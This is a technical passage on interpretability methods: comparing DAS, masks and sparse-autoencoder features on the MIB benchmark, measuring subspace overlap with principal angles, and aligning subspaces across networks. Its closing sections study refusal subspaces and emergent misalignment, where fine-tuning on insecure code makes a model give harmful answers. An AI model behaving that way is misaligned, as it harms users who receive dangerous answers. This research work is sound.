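Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a wider range of variables in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained masks on the causal model's predictions to select neurons, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features, so selection used the same supervision for all three.

Two of their tasks use multiple-choice questions. The causal model first finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base's correct answer is D, in fourth place, and the source's correct answer is in second place. Replacing the base's position variable with the source's should make the network output the base's second letter, while replacing the answer-letter variable should make it output the source's letter, regardless of its position. Mueller and colleagues could distinguish the two variables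 because they changed both the order and the letters between inputs.

The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The colour questions are simple, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and the science questions are at grade-school level.

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | A city's continent | Carry in addition |
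|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS came first. It is the only method that uses the causal model to learn its directions, while a mask selects from directions already fixed by another method or by the network's own axes. DAS also trains on the same kind of prediction that the benchmark scores. They therefore treat its score as a target for methods that learn their directions from the states alone. Its lead over masks on neurons still shows that directions not aligned with individual neurons are useful, since both methods have the same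 supervision.

DAS does not always score highest. For the answer letter in the science questions, replacing Gemma-2-2B's whole state at the best layer gave an IIA of 100 percent, compared with 94 percent for DAS. At some layers, the state evidently contains little besides the answer that affects the output. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole state at the best layer scored 99 percent for the position in the colour questions, so a high score in that case is not evidence that a method has isolated a variable.

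Local regions can come close to DAS on some of these tasks. Shafran and colleagues trained a mask to select from the regions' centres and directions, so this test did use the causal model. For a city's continent, the regions scored 85.7 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 81.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, against 84.2 and 81.1 percent for DAS. Shafran and colleagues took the DAS scores from Mueller and colleagues rather than rerunning DAS, so differences this small mean little. DAS was 1 to 8 points ahead for a city's country and language, and 12 and 21 points ahead for the multiple-choice position.

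Using only the centres of the regions hardly changed Gemma's results for cities but reduced the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39 percent. A city's attributes seem to depend on which region a hidden state lies in, while an answer's position depends on smaller differences within regions.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language networks, used the same benchmark for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on causal variables. The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and the other adds a small neural network during training.

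On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version raised the layer average from 75 to 84 percent for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The more complex version did about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find features the model does not contain, so these gains need further controls before anyone can attribute them to variables in the model.

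### Where DAS failed: the carry variable

In the addition task, the causal model computes whether the ones digits produce a carry, then adds the carry to the tens. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

No method found a convincing subspace for the carry. In Gemma-2-2B, the best DAS score was 35 percent, the same as replacing the whole state, and the highest score for any method was 44 percent. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS reached 65 percent, which they call only a faint sign of success. They suspect the scores differ because Llama's tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits.

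As with any low IIA, the cause is unclear. The models may add without computing a separate carry, or they may represent the carry non-linearly. The tanh version of DAS also reached only 65 percent in Llama, so this small departure from linearity did not help. Researchers have since studied the carry with more flexible alignment maps.

### Can sparse-autoencoder features replace a DAS subspace?

In all sixteen comparisons of IIA that Mueller and colleagues made, the layer average was 1 to 14 points lower for masks over sparse-autoencoder features than for masks over neurons. Sparse autoencoders should have an advantage because their directions don't have to align with individual neurons. Shafran and colleagues argue that a dictionary of separate directions scatters a multi-dimensional variable over many features, with nothing to show that those features belong together.

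These results are averages, so a few features might still suffice at particular places in a network. If so, researchers could describe a DAS subspace using features they have already catalogued. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* (2026) tests this possibility with *causal sparse distillation*. This procedure finds a subspace with DAS, then trains a second intervention, restricted to a small set of features from an existing sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the effects of swapping that subspace. The recovery score compares the restricted intervention with the original one.

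In Gemma and Qwen models, the recovery score was largely predicted by two measurements made before the distillation, which were how closely the directions of the top-ranked features aligned with the DAS subspace and the *stable rank* of the autoencoder's directions. Stable rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions spread. When the researchers predicted each case from all the others, these measurements gave an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Model size alone gave −2.00, much worse than guessing the average. Recovery was good at some sites in larger models, but at one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a working subspace that a few features could not reproduce.

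A high recovery score does not prove that the selected features are the right ones. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, a companion work, first tests the procedure on 16 synthetic cases with known answers. The procedure identified the correct features even when irrelevant ones were correlated with them, while masks and difference of means failed. The paper then compares the features selected in language models with random sets of the same size. The selected features did better at some sites on the multiple-choice task, but random sets could do just as well on RAVEL, so a high score there is weak evidence of which features make up the DAS subspace.

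## How can two subspaces be compared?

Two methods can score equally well on the same variable and still find different subspaces, so we need a measure of how closely two subspaces align. The same measure helps to show whether two variables share part of a subspace, and whether a second search finds the same subspace as the first.

### Why comparing basis vectors fails

DAS returns a matrix P whose columns form an orthonormal basis of a subspace. Comparing two such matrices column by column can be misleading, because a plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases. Let e1 and e2 be the directions of the first two axes. The bases (e1, e2) and (e2, −e1) span the same plane, but each vector in the first is at right angles to the corresponding vector in the second. Both cosines are 0, as they would be for two orthogonal planes.

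The swap depends only on P Pᵀ, so the DAS loss is the same for every orthonormal basis of a subspace. Two runs that find the same plane will therefore almost always return different columns of P.

The *Grassmannian* Gr(k, d) is the space whose points are the k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (Jensen and Zimmermann, 2025) identifies each point with the projection matrix P Pᵀ onto that subspace.

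The Grassmannian has dimension k(d − k), which is how many independent numbers it takes to specify a subspace. A basis matrix has dk entries. Its columns must have length one and be at right angles, which imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions. Another k(k − 1)/2 numbers only rotate the basis within the subspace. Subtracting both from dk leaves dk − k², or k(d − k). A line in the two-neuron AND network takes one number, the angle of its direction. A plane in a state with 512 entries takes 1,020, four fewer than the 1,024 entries that DAS learns.

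### Principal angles

*Principal angles* describe how two subspaces S and T lie relative to each other, whatever their bases. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, define them by a series of best matches:

1. Find the unit vector in S and the unit vector in T that have the largest dot product. The angle between them is the first principal angle.
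2. Look for the best-matching pair again, but only among vectors at right angles to the ones already chosen from the same subspace. This gives the second angle.
3. Continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

Two subspaces of m and n dimensions can be compared by their principal angles, a list of min(m, n) angles between 0 and 90 degrees, ordered from smallest to largest.

In practice nobody searches for the pairs one at a time. Put an orthonormal basis of S into the columns of a matrix A and one of T into the columns of B. Any unit vector in S is Aa for some unit vector a of coordinates, and any unit vector in T is Bb. Their dot product is aᵀ(AᵀB)b. The largest value this can take is the largest *singular value* of AᵀB, meaning the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. The later matches give the remaining singular values, so

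**cosine of the i-th principal angle = i-th singular value of AᵀB**

Björck and Golub published this way of computing the angles in 1973.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two planes, one with the basis e1 and e2 and the other with the basis e1 and 0.5 e2 + 0.866 e3. The dot products between their basis vectors form the matrix AᵀB, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Its singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the line along e1 and meet there at 60 degrees.

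If we turn the second basis by 45 degrees within its plane, the rows of AᵀB become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.35, 0.35), but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5. The singular value of 1 shows that the planes share a line, which no single entry of the new matrix shows.

The number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection, as *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out. Noise in measured subspaces keeps the angles from being exactly zero, so in practice one counts the cosines above a threshold just below 1. The largest angle limits how far apart the subspaces can be, because every unit vector in one lies within that angle of some unit vector in the other, as *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (Aguié, Even and Massoulié, 2026) explains. In the example, e2 is 60 degrees from the second plane, and no vector in the first plane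 is farther away. If the largest angle between two subspaces of equal dimension is zero, they are identical.

### Distances and overlap

Researchers often reduce the list of angles θ₁, θ₂, … to one number. The table gives four common choices for the example.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic distance | √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), in radians | 1.047 |
| Chordal distance | √(sin² θ₁ + sin² θ₂ + …) | 0.866 |
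| Mean cosine | average of cos θᵢ | 0.75 |
| Overlap | average of cos² θᵢ | 0.625 |

The *geodesic distance* is the length of the shortest path between two points on the Grassmannian. In the example, this path rotates the second direction steadily from e2 through 60 degrees, so the distance is 1.047 radians. The *chordal distance* is, up to a constant factor, the straight-line distance between the two projection matrices. *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* (2026) defines both and uses the chordal distance for its comparisons. The two distances are nearly equal when the angles are small and differ most when the subspaces are far apart. For example, two subspaces that differ only by a single right angle have a geodesic distance of 1.571 but a chordal distance of 1.

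The *overlap* is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller one lies inside the larger. It doesn't require computing the angles, as the formula in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) makes clear:

**overlap = (sum of the squared entries of AᵀB) / min(m, n)**

When both subspaces have k dimensions, the squared chordal distance equals k × (1 − overlap), so the two measures carry the same information.

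Squared cosines also measure how much of a difference a swap carries over when it uses the wrong subspace. Suppose a network holds a variable in the first plane, and we swap values in the second plane by mistake. If the source differs from the base by one unit along e1, the swap carries over the whole difference. If it differs by one unit along e2, the patched state moves by only 0.25 along e2, and by 0.43 along e3, which is unrelated to the variable. Averaged over all directions in the first plane, the swap carries over 62.5 percent of the difference, which is the overlap between the planes.

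### What chance alone would give

An overlap means little until we know what two unrelated subspaces would score. Consider a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d. Now choose the axes so that the first n of them span the larger subspace. The part of the vector inside that subspace then has an average squared length of n/d. The overlap averages this squared length over the directions of the smaller subspace, so

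**expected overlap of random subspaces = max(m, n)/d**

The chance level of overlap can be almost zero or more than a half. For two four-dimensional subspaces of a state with 5,120 entries, it is 4/5,120, or 0.0008, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) confirmed by simulation. For subspaces of 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions in a state with 4,096 entries, it is about 0.52. The dimensions of these two subspaces add up to 143 more than the state has, so the subspaces must share at least 143 dimensions, and at least 143 of their principal angles are zero, whatever they represent. An overlap of 0.52 would therefore be far above chance for the four-dimensional subspaces but only at chance for the larger ones.

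Random overlaps also stay close to their average. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate distribution for them and apply it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. In GPT-2 Small, each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of a state with 768 entries. Under their formula, random overlaps average 0.083, with a standard deviation of only 0.0017. An overlap of 0.09, though hardly larger than the average, would be about four standard deviations above it.

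Angles can be misleading in the same way. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces when the state has about 4,000 entries. A mean angle of 80 degrees would therefore be far from what chance produces, even though it looks close to a right angle.

### Far above chance, but small

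In spaces with thousands of dimensions, the similarity between two directions is often statistically significant but small. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times as large and would occur by chance less than once in a billion pairs, so two directions with that cosine are almost certainly related. But the square of 0.1 is 0.01, so a swap along one direction would carry over only 1 percent of a difference along the other.

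*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares the subspaces of the weight changes made by fine-tuning a vision transformer on eight different tasks. The average overlap between two tasks was 0.179, which is 9.9 times the chance level of 0.018. Still, about 82 percent of one task's subspace, measured by squared length, lies outside the other's on average.

The ratio of overlap to chance is a poor substitute for the overlap because the ratio cannot exceed d/max(m, n), which is 1,280 for the four-dimensional pair above and 1.9 for the pair with about 2,100 dimensions each. Reporting the overlap next to its chance level avoids the problem.

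### What a single number hides

Different lists of principal angles can give the same overlap. Two planes in four dimensions with both principal angles at about 38 degrees have an overlap of 0.625, the same as in the book example. But those planes have no direction in common, while the pages of the book share a line. The overlap alone therefore can't show whether two variables use a common direction, and we need the list of angles to tell.

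Some researchers report only the largest cosine. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts this among the standard scores for how well a model's image and text representations align, but also examines all the cosines. The largest cosine can be 1 for reasons unrelated to the network. For example, any two planes in three dimensions share a line, so their largest cosine is 1 even when the planes are at right angles.

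*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) instead averages the cosines without squaring them when it compares DAS subspaces. In the book example, this gives 0.75 rather than 0.625. The two averages differ by a much larger factor near chance. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 0.004 and the mean cosine is roughly 0.05. Readers can't compare numbers from papers that average differently unless the papers also give the angles.

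Overlap and chordal distance are harder to interpret when the subspaces have different dimensions. Dividing the overlap by the smaller dimension gives a line inside a plane a score of 1, even though the two subspaces differ. It also makes a large subspace look similar to most others, since a single random direction has an expected overlap of 0.5 with any subspace that has half as many dimensions as the state. The chordal distance depends on which formula is used. For a line inside a plane, the formula based on principal angles gives 0, but the distance between the projection matrices, with the usual factor of 1/√2, gives 0.71.

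*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares subspaces of unequal dimension by cutting the larger basis down to the size of the smaller. This makes sense if the basis vectors are ordered by importance, as principal components are. DAS columns are not ordered this way, so cutting the basis would remove arbitrary directions and could change the result. For DAS, it is safer to keep both subspaces whole and state their dimensions.

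### Baselines that ignore how states are spread

The chance level of max(m, n)/d assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real states are not spread evenly. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) note in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that transformer states cluster in a narrow cone and that a few dimensions have far more variance than the rest. Two searches may therefore find overlapping subspaces only because both pick out high-variance directions.

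The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If all the variation in a state with 4,096 entries took place in 100 dimensions, two random directions within those dimensions would have an expected squared cosine of 0.01. A cosine of 0.1 would then be typical of chance, whereas under the uniform baseline it would be a one-in-a-billion event.

The search method can also raise the overlap between two subspaces. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) starts each 32-dimensional DAS basis at a random position inside the span of the leading principal components. If training then stayed within a span of, for example, 256 dimensions, the chance overlap between two runs would be 32/256, or 0.125, whereas the uniform formula for a state with 4,096 entries gives 0.008. Compared with a baseline of uniformly random subspaces, the two runs would therefore look similar even if they shared only the span in which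 they started.

Other baselines account for some of the structure in the data or the architecture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads with random matrices weighted by the data, and finds that the subspaces most heads read from and write to are about as similar as this baseline predicts. Another baseline is an untrained network. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found that even an untrained model's outputs overlapped slightly more with those of trained models than random subspaces would. The paper suggests that this extra overlap comes from the architecture, since any transformer gives similar outputs for nearly identical inputs.

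Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating their random distribution as a strict null hypothesis. They recommend building baselines from the observed weights, because even the type of weight comparison whose overlaps came closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread. By the same reasoning, a good baseline for two DAS subspaces would come from running the same search on shuffled counterfactual answers, because the original and shuffled runs would use the same states and starting procedure.

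### Which inner product?

Every cosine so far uses the ordinary dot product, which weights all entries of a state equally. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. We can double an activation in a network and halve the weights that multiply it without changing any output, so the angle depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

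Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 to settle the choice using the *unembedding*, the matrix that turns a language model's final state into one score, or logit, per token. Each token has its own vector in this matrix, and Σ denotes the covariance of these vectors. Their *causal inner product* of two directions u and v is

**⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v**

The inner product xᵀΣ^(−1)y, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, gives more weight to directions in which those vectors vary little. Park and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, concepts that can change independently of each other are orthogonal in this inner product. To compute principal angles with it, one first whitens the states by multiplying each by Σ^(−1/2), then uses the ordinary dot product.

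Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps carry a concept from one language to another. They took directions for concepts such as male and female, whitened the spaces of both languages, and fitted a rotation from one to the other. They measured the cosine between the transported direction and the concept's direction in the target language. As a control, they repeated the procedure with covariance matrices that had the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. If the causal inner product captured something about meaning, the real matrices should have done better than these.

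Whitening with the real matrices did no better than whitening with the false ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3 percent of cases and the false ones in 51.0 percent (p = 0.95). The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both, so there was hardly any benefit for the real eigenvectors to explain. This is evidence against using the causal inner product for this kind of transport, but it does not contradict the orthogonality theorem, which concerns concepts within one model.

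Effects on predictions give another reason to doubt that plain distance is the right measure. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests changes to the final state in ten language models along the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. This happens because a prediction depends mainly on small differences between a few plausible tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the".

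However, the effect varied with the text. The total change in the prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model. The directions that matter depend on which tokens are plausible at that point, so probably no fixed inner product can weight them correctly for every input. The ordinary dot product at least has a clear interpretation for comparing two DAS subspaces. The swap also uses it, so the squared cosine is the share of a difference that the swap carries over.

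### Subspaces in two separately trained networks

Principal angles only make sense between subspaces of the same space. If two networks' states have different numbers of entries, the dot product between them is undefined. If the numbers match, the angles can be computed but aren't meaningful, because the hundredth entry of one network's state has no connection to the hundredth entry of the other's.

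In the AND network, the score is the sum of both neurons minus 1.8, so swapping the neurons produces a second network with exactly the same answers. However, p enters along (0.94, 0.34) in the first network and along (0.34, 0.94) in the second, and these directions are 50 degrees apart. In larger networks, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate has a similar effect. The random starting weights determine which of the many equivalent versions training produces.

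*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m that differed only in their random seeds. From the second block onward, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the states of the others less accurately than replacing every state with the average. With one rotation fitted for each pair of copies, the autoencoder explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones.

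McCann did not test models larger than 71 million parameters. He reports that the autoencoders' directions matched across copies with cosines above 0.9 before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the copies. The recovery after fitting is the more reliable result.

The standard way to fit such a rotation is *orthogonal Procrustes analysis*. It runs both networks on the same inputs and finds the rotation R that makes the rotated states of one as close as possible to those of the other:

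**minimise the sum over inputs of ‖R × (state in network 1) − (state in network 2)‖²**

The principal angles between the two networks' subspaces are meaningful only after applying the fitted map R to the first network's subspace. The angles then measure similarity relative to that fit, so they are unreliable if the fit is poor.

Comparing values across inputs also avoids fitting a map. If two models process the same thousand inputs, any output of either model gives a list of a thousand values, one per input, so a list from one model can be compared entry by entry with a list from the other. *Sequences of Logits* compares the logits of different language models this way.

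Separately initialised models have no natural correspondence between their representation spaces, so a subspace from one can serve as a control in experiments on another. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests whether a bilingual model uses the same subspace for answers in both languages. Overlap alone cannot show that a model uses a direction, so the paper removes the subspace found in one language and measures how much this damages answers in the other. As a control, it removes a subspace taken from a separately initialised model instead. If removing that subspace did as much damage, the effect could not be specific to what the two languages share within one model.

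### Model Alignment Search

Procrustes analysis matches whole states, including parts that have no influence on behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduces a method of the same name (MAS), which fits the map by swapping values between networks and checking how the networks then behave. MAS extends DAS to two or more networks. Each network has its own matrix Q, which combines a rotation with a single scaling factor because one network may have larger activations than another. Training proceeds as in DAS, except that the base input runs on network 1 and the source input on network 2, each network's Q transforms its own state, and gradient descent adjusts both matrices.

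The training includes swaps between the networks in both directions and swaps within each network. The swaps within a network help keep behaviourally irrelevant information out of the swapped coordinates.

The two AND networks show the effect of using separate matrices. The base is (false, true) in the first network, with state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (true, false) in the second, with state (0.34, 0.94). The source's coordinate along the second network's direction for p is 1. Setting the base's coordinate along the first network's direction for p to 1 produces (0.60, 1.28), the first network's usual state for (true, true), and the answer changes to "true". If we instead read the source along the first network's direction, its coordinate is only 0.64, the patched neurons add up to 1.42, and the answer stays "false".

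A successful alignment makes the chosen subspaces correspond by construction, so there is no angle between them left to measure. The evidence that an alignment succeeded is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Grant reports the IIA for the worst direction of transfer, which matters because a swap might work from network 1 to network 2 but not the other way.

*Model stitching*, an older method, does not have this requirement. It learns a one-way map from the whole state of one network to a usable state for another. Grant compared the methods on pairs of small recurrent networks that count symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Stitching succeeded almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, while MAS and DAS needed about four dimensions. A stitching map replaces the entire target state, so it only has to supply one adequate state for each behaviour. It can also use information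 that the first network ignores. Stitching needs a separate map for each ordered pair of networks, whereas MAS needs one per network.

Grant also compared MAS with two correlational measures, *representational similarity analysis* and *centred kernel alignment*, which measure whether inputs with similar states in one network also have similar states in the other. Both gave recurrent networks and transformers a higher similarity than the swaps did. The recurrent networks carry a running count in their state, while the transformers recompute it at each step, so swapping a single transformer state does not transfer the count. The correlational measures cannot detect this difference because they do not involve changing a state and observing the result.

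In another test, Grant used recurrent networks that each had to count and then either repeat the number, round it to a multiple of three, or give its remainder after division by four. DAS found a subspace for the number in each network. Swaps between networks with different tasks worked less well than swaps within a network, which suggests that the tasks had led them to represent numbers differently. A low score can also mean that gradient descent failed to find a good alignment, but swaps between networks with the same task worked well, which makes that explanation less likely.

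The largest models Grant tested had 1.5 billion parameters. He fine-tuned some copies to be toxic and others to be non-toxic, and found that transfer between toxic models worked better than transfer from toxic to non-toxic ones. But transfer between non-toxic models worked no better than transfer from non-toxic to toxic ones. All his experiments aligned two networks at a time, and he leaves open whether adding more networks would help the search or make the alignments worse.

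## What have comparisons of subspaces shown about language models?

All the subspaces at one site in a language model lie in the same space, so researchers can compare them without first fitting a map between networks. Several studies in 2026 compared subspaces for different tasks, behaviours and methods.

### One variable in several tasks

Llama-3.1-8B can answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests these possibilities on four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition), running DAS separately for each task and layer to look for the starting value, the offset and the answer.

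The four tasks gave similar results. Just before the feed-forward block (MLP) of layer 18, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace had an IIA of 93 percent for the starting month and 98 percent for the offset. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reached 85 percent. The model therefore seems to combine the starting month and the offset in this MLP.

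The researchers then compared the subspaces that different tasks use for the same variable. The average cosine between answer subspaces rose around layers 16 to 20, far above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. This baseline is probably too low, because each DAS run started among the leading principal components of the states. But runs at every layer started this way, so the starting point alone doesn't explain why the overlap peaks near the layer where the model does the addition.

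The strongest evidence that tasks share a representation of the sum comes from swaps between them. If months and addition share one, then replacing the answer subspace in a months question with its value from "6 + 8 =" should produce "February". At layer 18, this swap produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers months questions correctly without intervention. For all three cyclic tasks, the predicted answer appeared at least 40 percent of the time. The months and weekdays prompts didn't produce the number "14", so the later layers must have converted the sum into a month or weekday.

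Swaps in the opposite direction often recovered the sum that the model had computed before converting it to a month. Patching from a months question into an addition prompt produced this sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt. The model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong, since the swap produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases for questions it got wrong, like "twenty months after October".

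These swaps used the answer subspaces of both tasks together, up to 24 dimensions for months and addition, so they don't isolate the part the two subspaces share. The weekday results also depend on counting Monday as 5, a numbering the researchers chose after seeing which answers the swaps produced.

The neurons give more specific evidence of sharing. In layer 18, 28 MLP neurons write strongly to the answer subspace for addition. They include all 16 neurons that write strongly to the months subspace and all 15 that write strongly to the weekdays subspace. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent.

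### One number in text and images

A model can also reach the same number from different kinds of input. *Beyond the Readout* studies Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images, on addition and subtraction problems in either format. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, the researchers used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for the result in layer 43 of 48, where states have 3,840 entries.

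Instead of measuring angles, they tested how well a subspace from one condition works in another:

**recovery = (IIA of borrowed subspace − IIA of random subspace) / (IIA of own subspace − IIA of random subspace)**

The random subspace lies within the span of the leading principal components, which makes it a fairer baseline than one drawn from the whole space. The table shows average recovery when the researchers borrowed the subspace directly and when they first fitted a rotation and a scaling factor.

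| What differs between the conditions | Borrowed directly | With fitted rotation and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Addition or subtraction | 77% | 83% |
| Text or image | 53% | 91% |
| Both | 38% | 81% |

The first column shows that Gemma uses similar directions for addition and subtraction, but less similar ones for text and images. To fit the rotation, the researchers measured how the 22 coordinates changed when the result went from, for example, 52 to 71, both in text and in images. They then looked for one rotation and one scaling factor that turned all the text changes into the corresponding image changes, and tested the fit on problems they had left out.

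After the fit, the intervention changes the state within the image condition's own subspace, and only the coordinates of the change come from text. The 91 percent result therefore shows that the numbers have a similar arrangement in both subspaces, but not that the text directions work in images. For example, if the change from 52 to 71 is twice as long as some other change in the text subspace, it is roughly twice as long in the image subspace too.

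DAS can return any orthonormal basis, so a rotation would be necessary even if the two subspaces were identical. It is therefore unsurprising that scaling the coordinates without a rotation recovered less than 1 percent. The 53 percent figure is better evidence of how closely the directions themselves agree. A random rotation also failed. An unrestricted linear map recovered 96 percent, only slightly more than the scaled rotation.

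The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers tested whether the shared arrangement reflects only the next digit. They split each subspace into the nine dimensions that the output layer uses to distinguish the ten digits and the remaining 13. Using only those 13, they could still identify numbers left out of the fit 75.5 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance. They then swapped only these 13 dimensions between numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the first digit, but in 77.6 percent of cases its second digit matched the number that the swapped dimensions came from. The subspace therefore contains more information about the number than its next digit.

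### Do overlapping behaviours affect each other?

Interventions that change one behaviour of a language model often change others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* examines whether overlap between subspaces predicts these side effects. Its main experiment concerns refusals of five kinds of request: those that are harmful, sexual, or deceptive, those that breach copyright, and those that violate the provider's policies.

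For each request, the researchers recorded the model's final state after an instruction to comply and after an instruction to refuse. They took the differences between these states and removed two directions that correlated strongly with the decision to refuse. They used the first two principal components of what remained to form the category's subspace. They also resampled the training requests and repeated the procedure to see how much a category's subspace depended on the sample.

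| Model | Overlap between categories | Overlap between refits of one category | Random overlap | Correlation of overlap with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.0005 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.0005 | 0.21 |

The categories' subspaces overlap hundreds of times more than random subspaces would, but a more useful comparison is with refits of the same category. In Llama and Mistral, the subspaces of two different categories overlap about as much as two estimates of the same category's subspace, so the procedure may not distinguish the categories in these models at all. The comparison is rough because the between-category figures are averages over twelve layers, while the refits come from one of those layers.

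The researchers measured side effects by deleting one category's subspace and recording how much the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY" changed for every category. In Llama, it changed by an average of 4.06 for the category whose subspace was deleted and 3.71 for the others. Deleting a random two-dimensional subspace changed it by only 0.013. The subspaces clearly affect refusal, but their overlap poorly predicts which category a deletion will affect most. Overlap accounts for only 18, 3 and 5 percent of the variation in side effects (the squares of the correlations in the table).

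The correlations might be higher if both measurements used the same subspaces. The researchers computed the overlaps after removing the decision directions, but the subspaces they deleted still contained those directions. A more basic limitation is that two subspaces have a single overlap value, while the side effects often depend on which one is deleted. Gemma's subspaces for sexual content and disinformation had an overlap of only 0.02. On a second set of requests, deleting the sexual content subspace lowered the margin for disinformation by 3.74, while deleting the disinformation subspace raised the margin for sexual content by 0.58.

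The researchers propose that deleting a subspace has larger effects when it lies close to the directions for the decision. This would explain how two categories with little overlap can affect each other, since deleting either subspace can change the decision. The pattern was clearer in Llama and Gemma than in Mistral.

### The persona subspace

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether the fine-tuning uses directions the model already has.

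The experiment uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model processes the same response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Since the response is identical, the difference between the model's internal states should reflect how it represents the speaker. For each of four domains, including code and sports, the leading four directions of these differences form a persona subspace.

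The average overlap between persona subspaces from different domains was 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. The same procedure gave a higher overlap, 0.801, for writing style, so an overlap far above chance isn't strong evidence of a common persona. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code, which makes the style subspaces agree across domains.

A more informative test is whether the persona subspace is part of the style subspace. The study combined the four domains to get one eight-dimensional subspace each for persona, style and topic. Persona had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic. About 82 percent of the persona subspace, measured by squared length, therefore lies outside the style subspace. But the overlap with style is more than 100 times the chance level of 0.0016, so the two are not independent.

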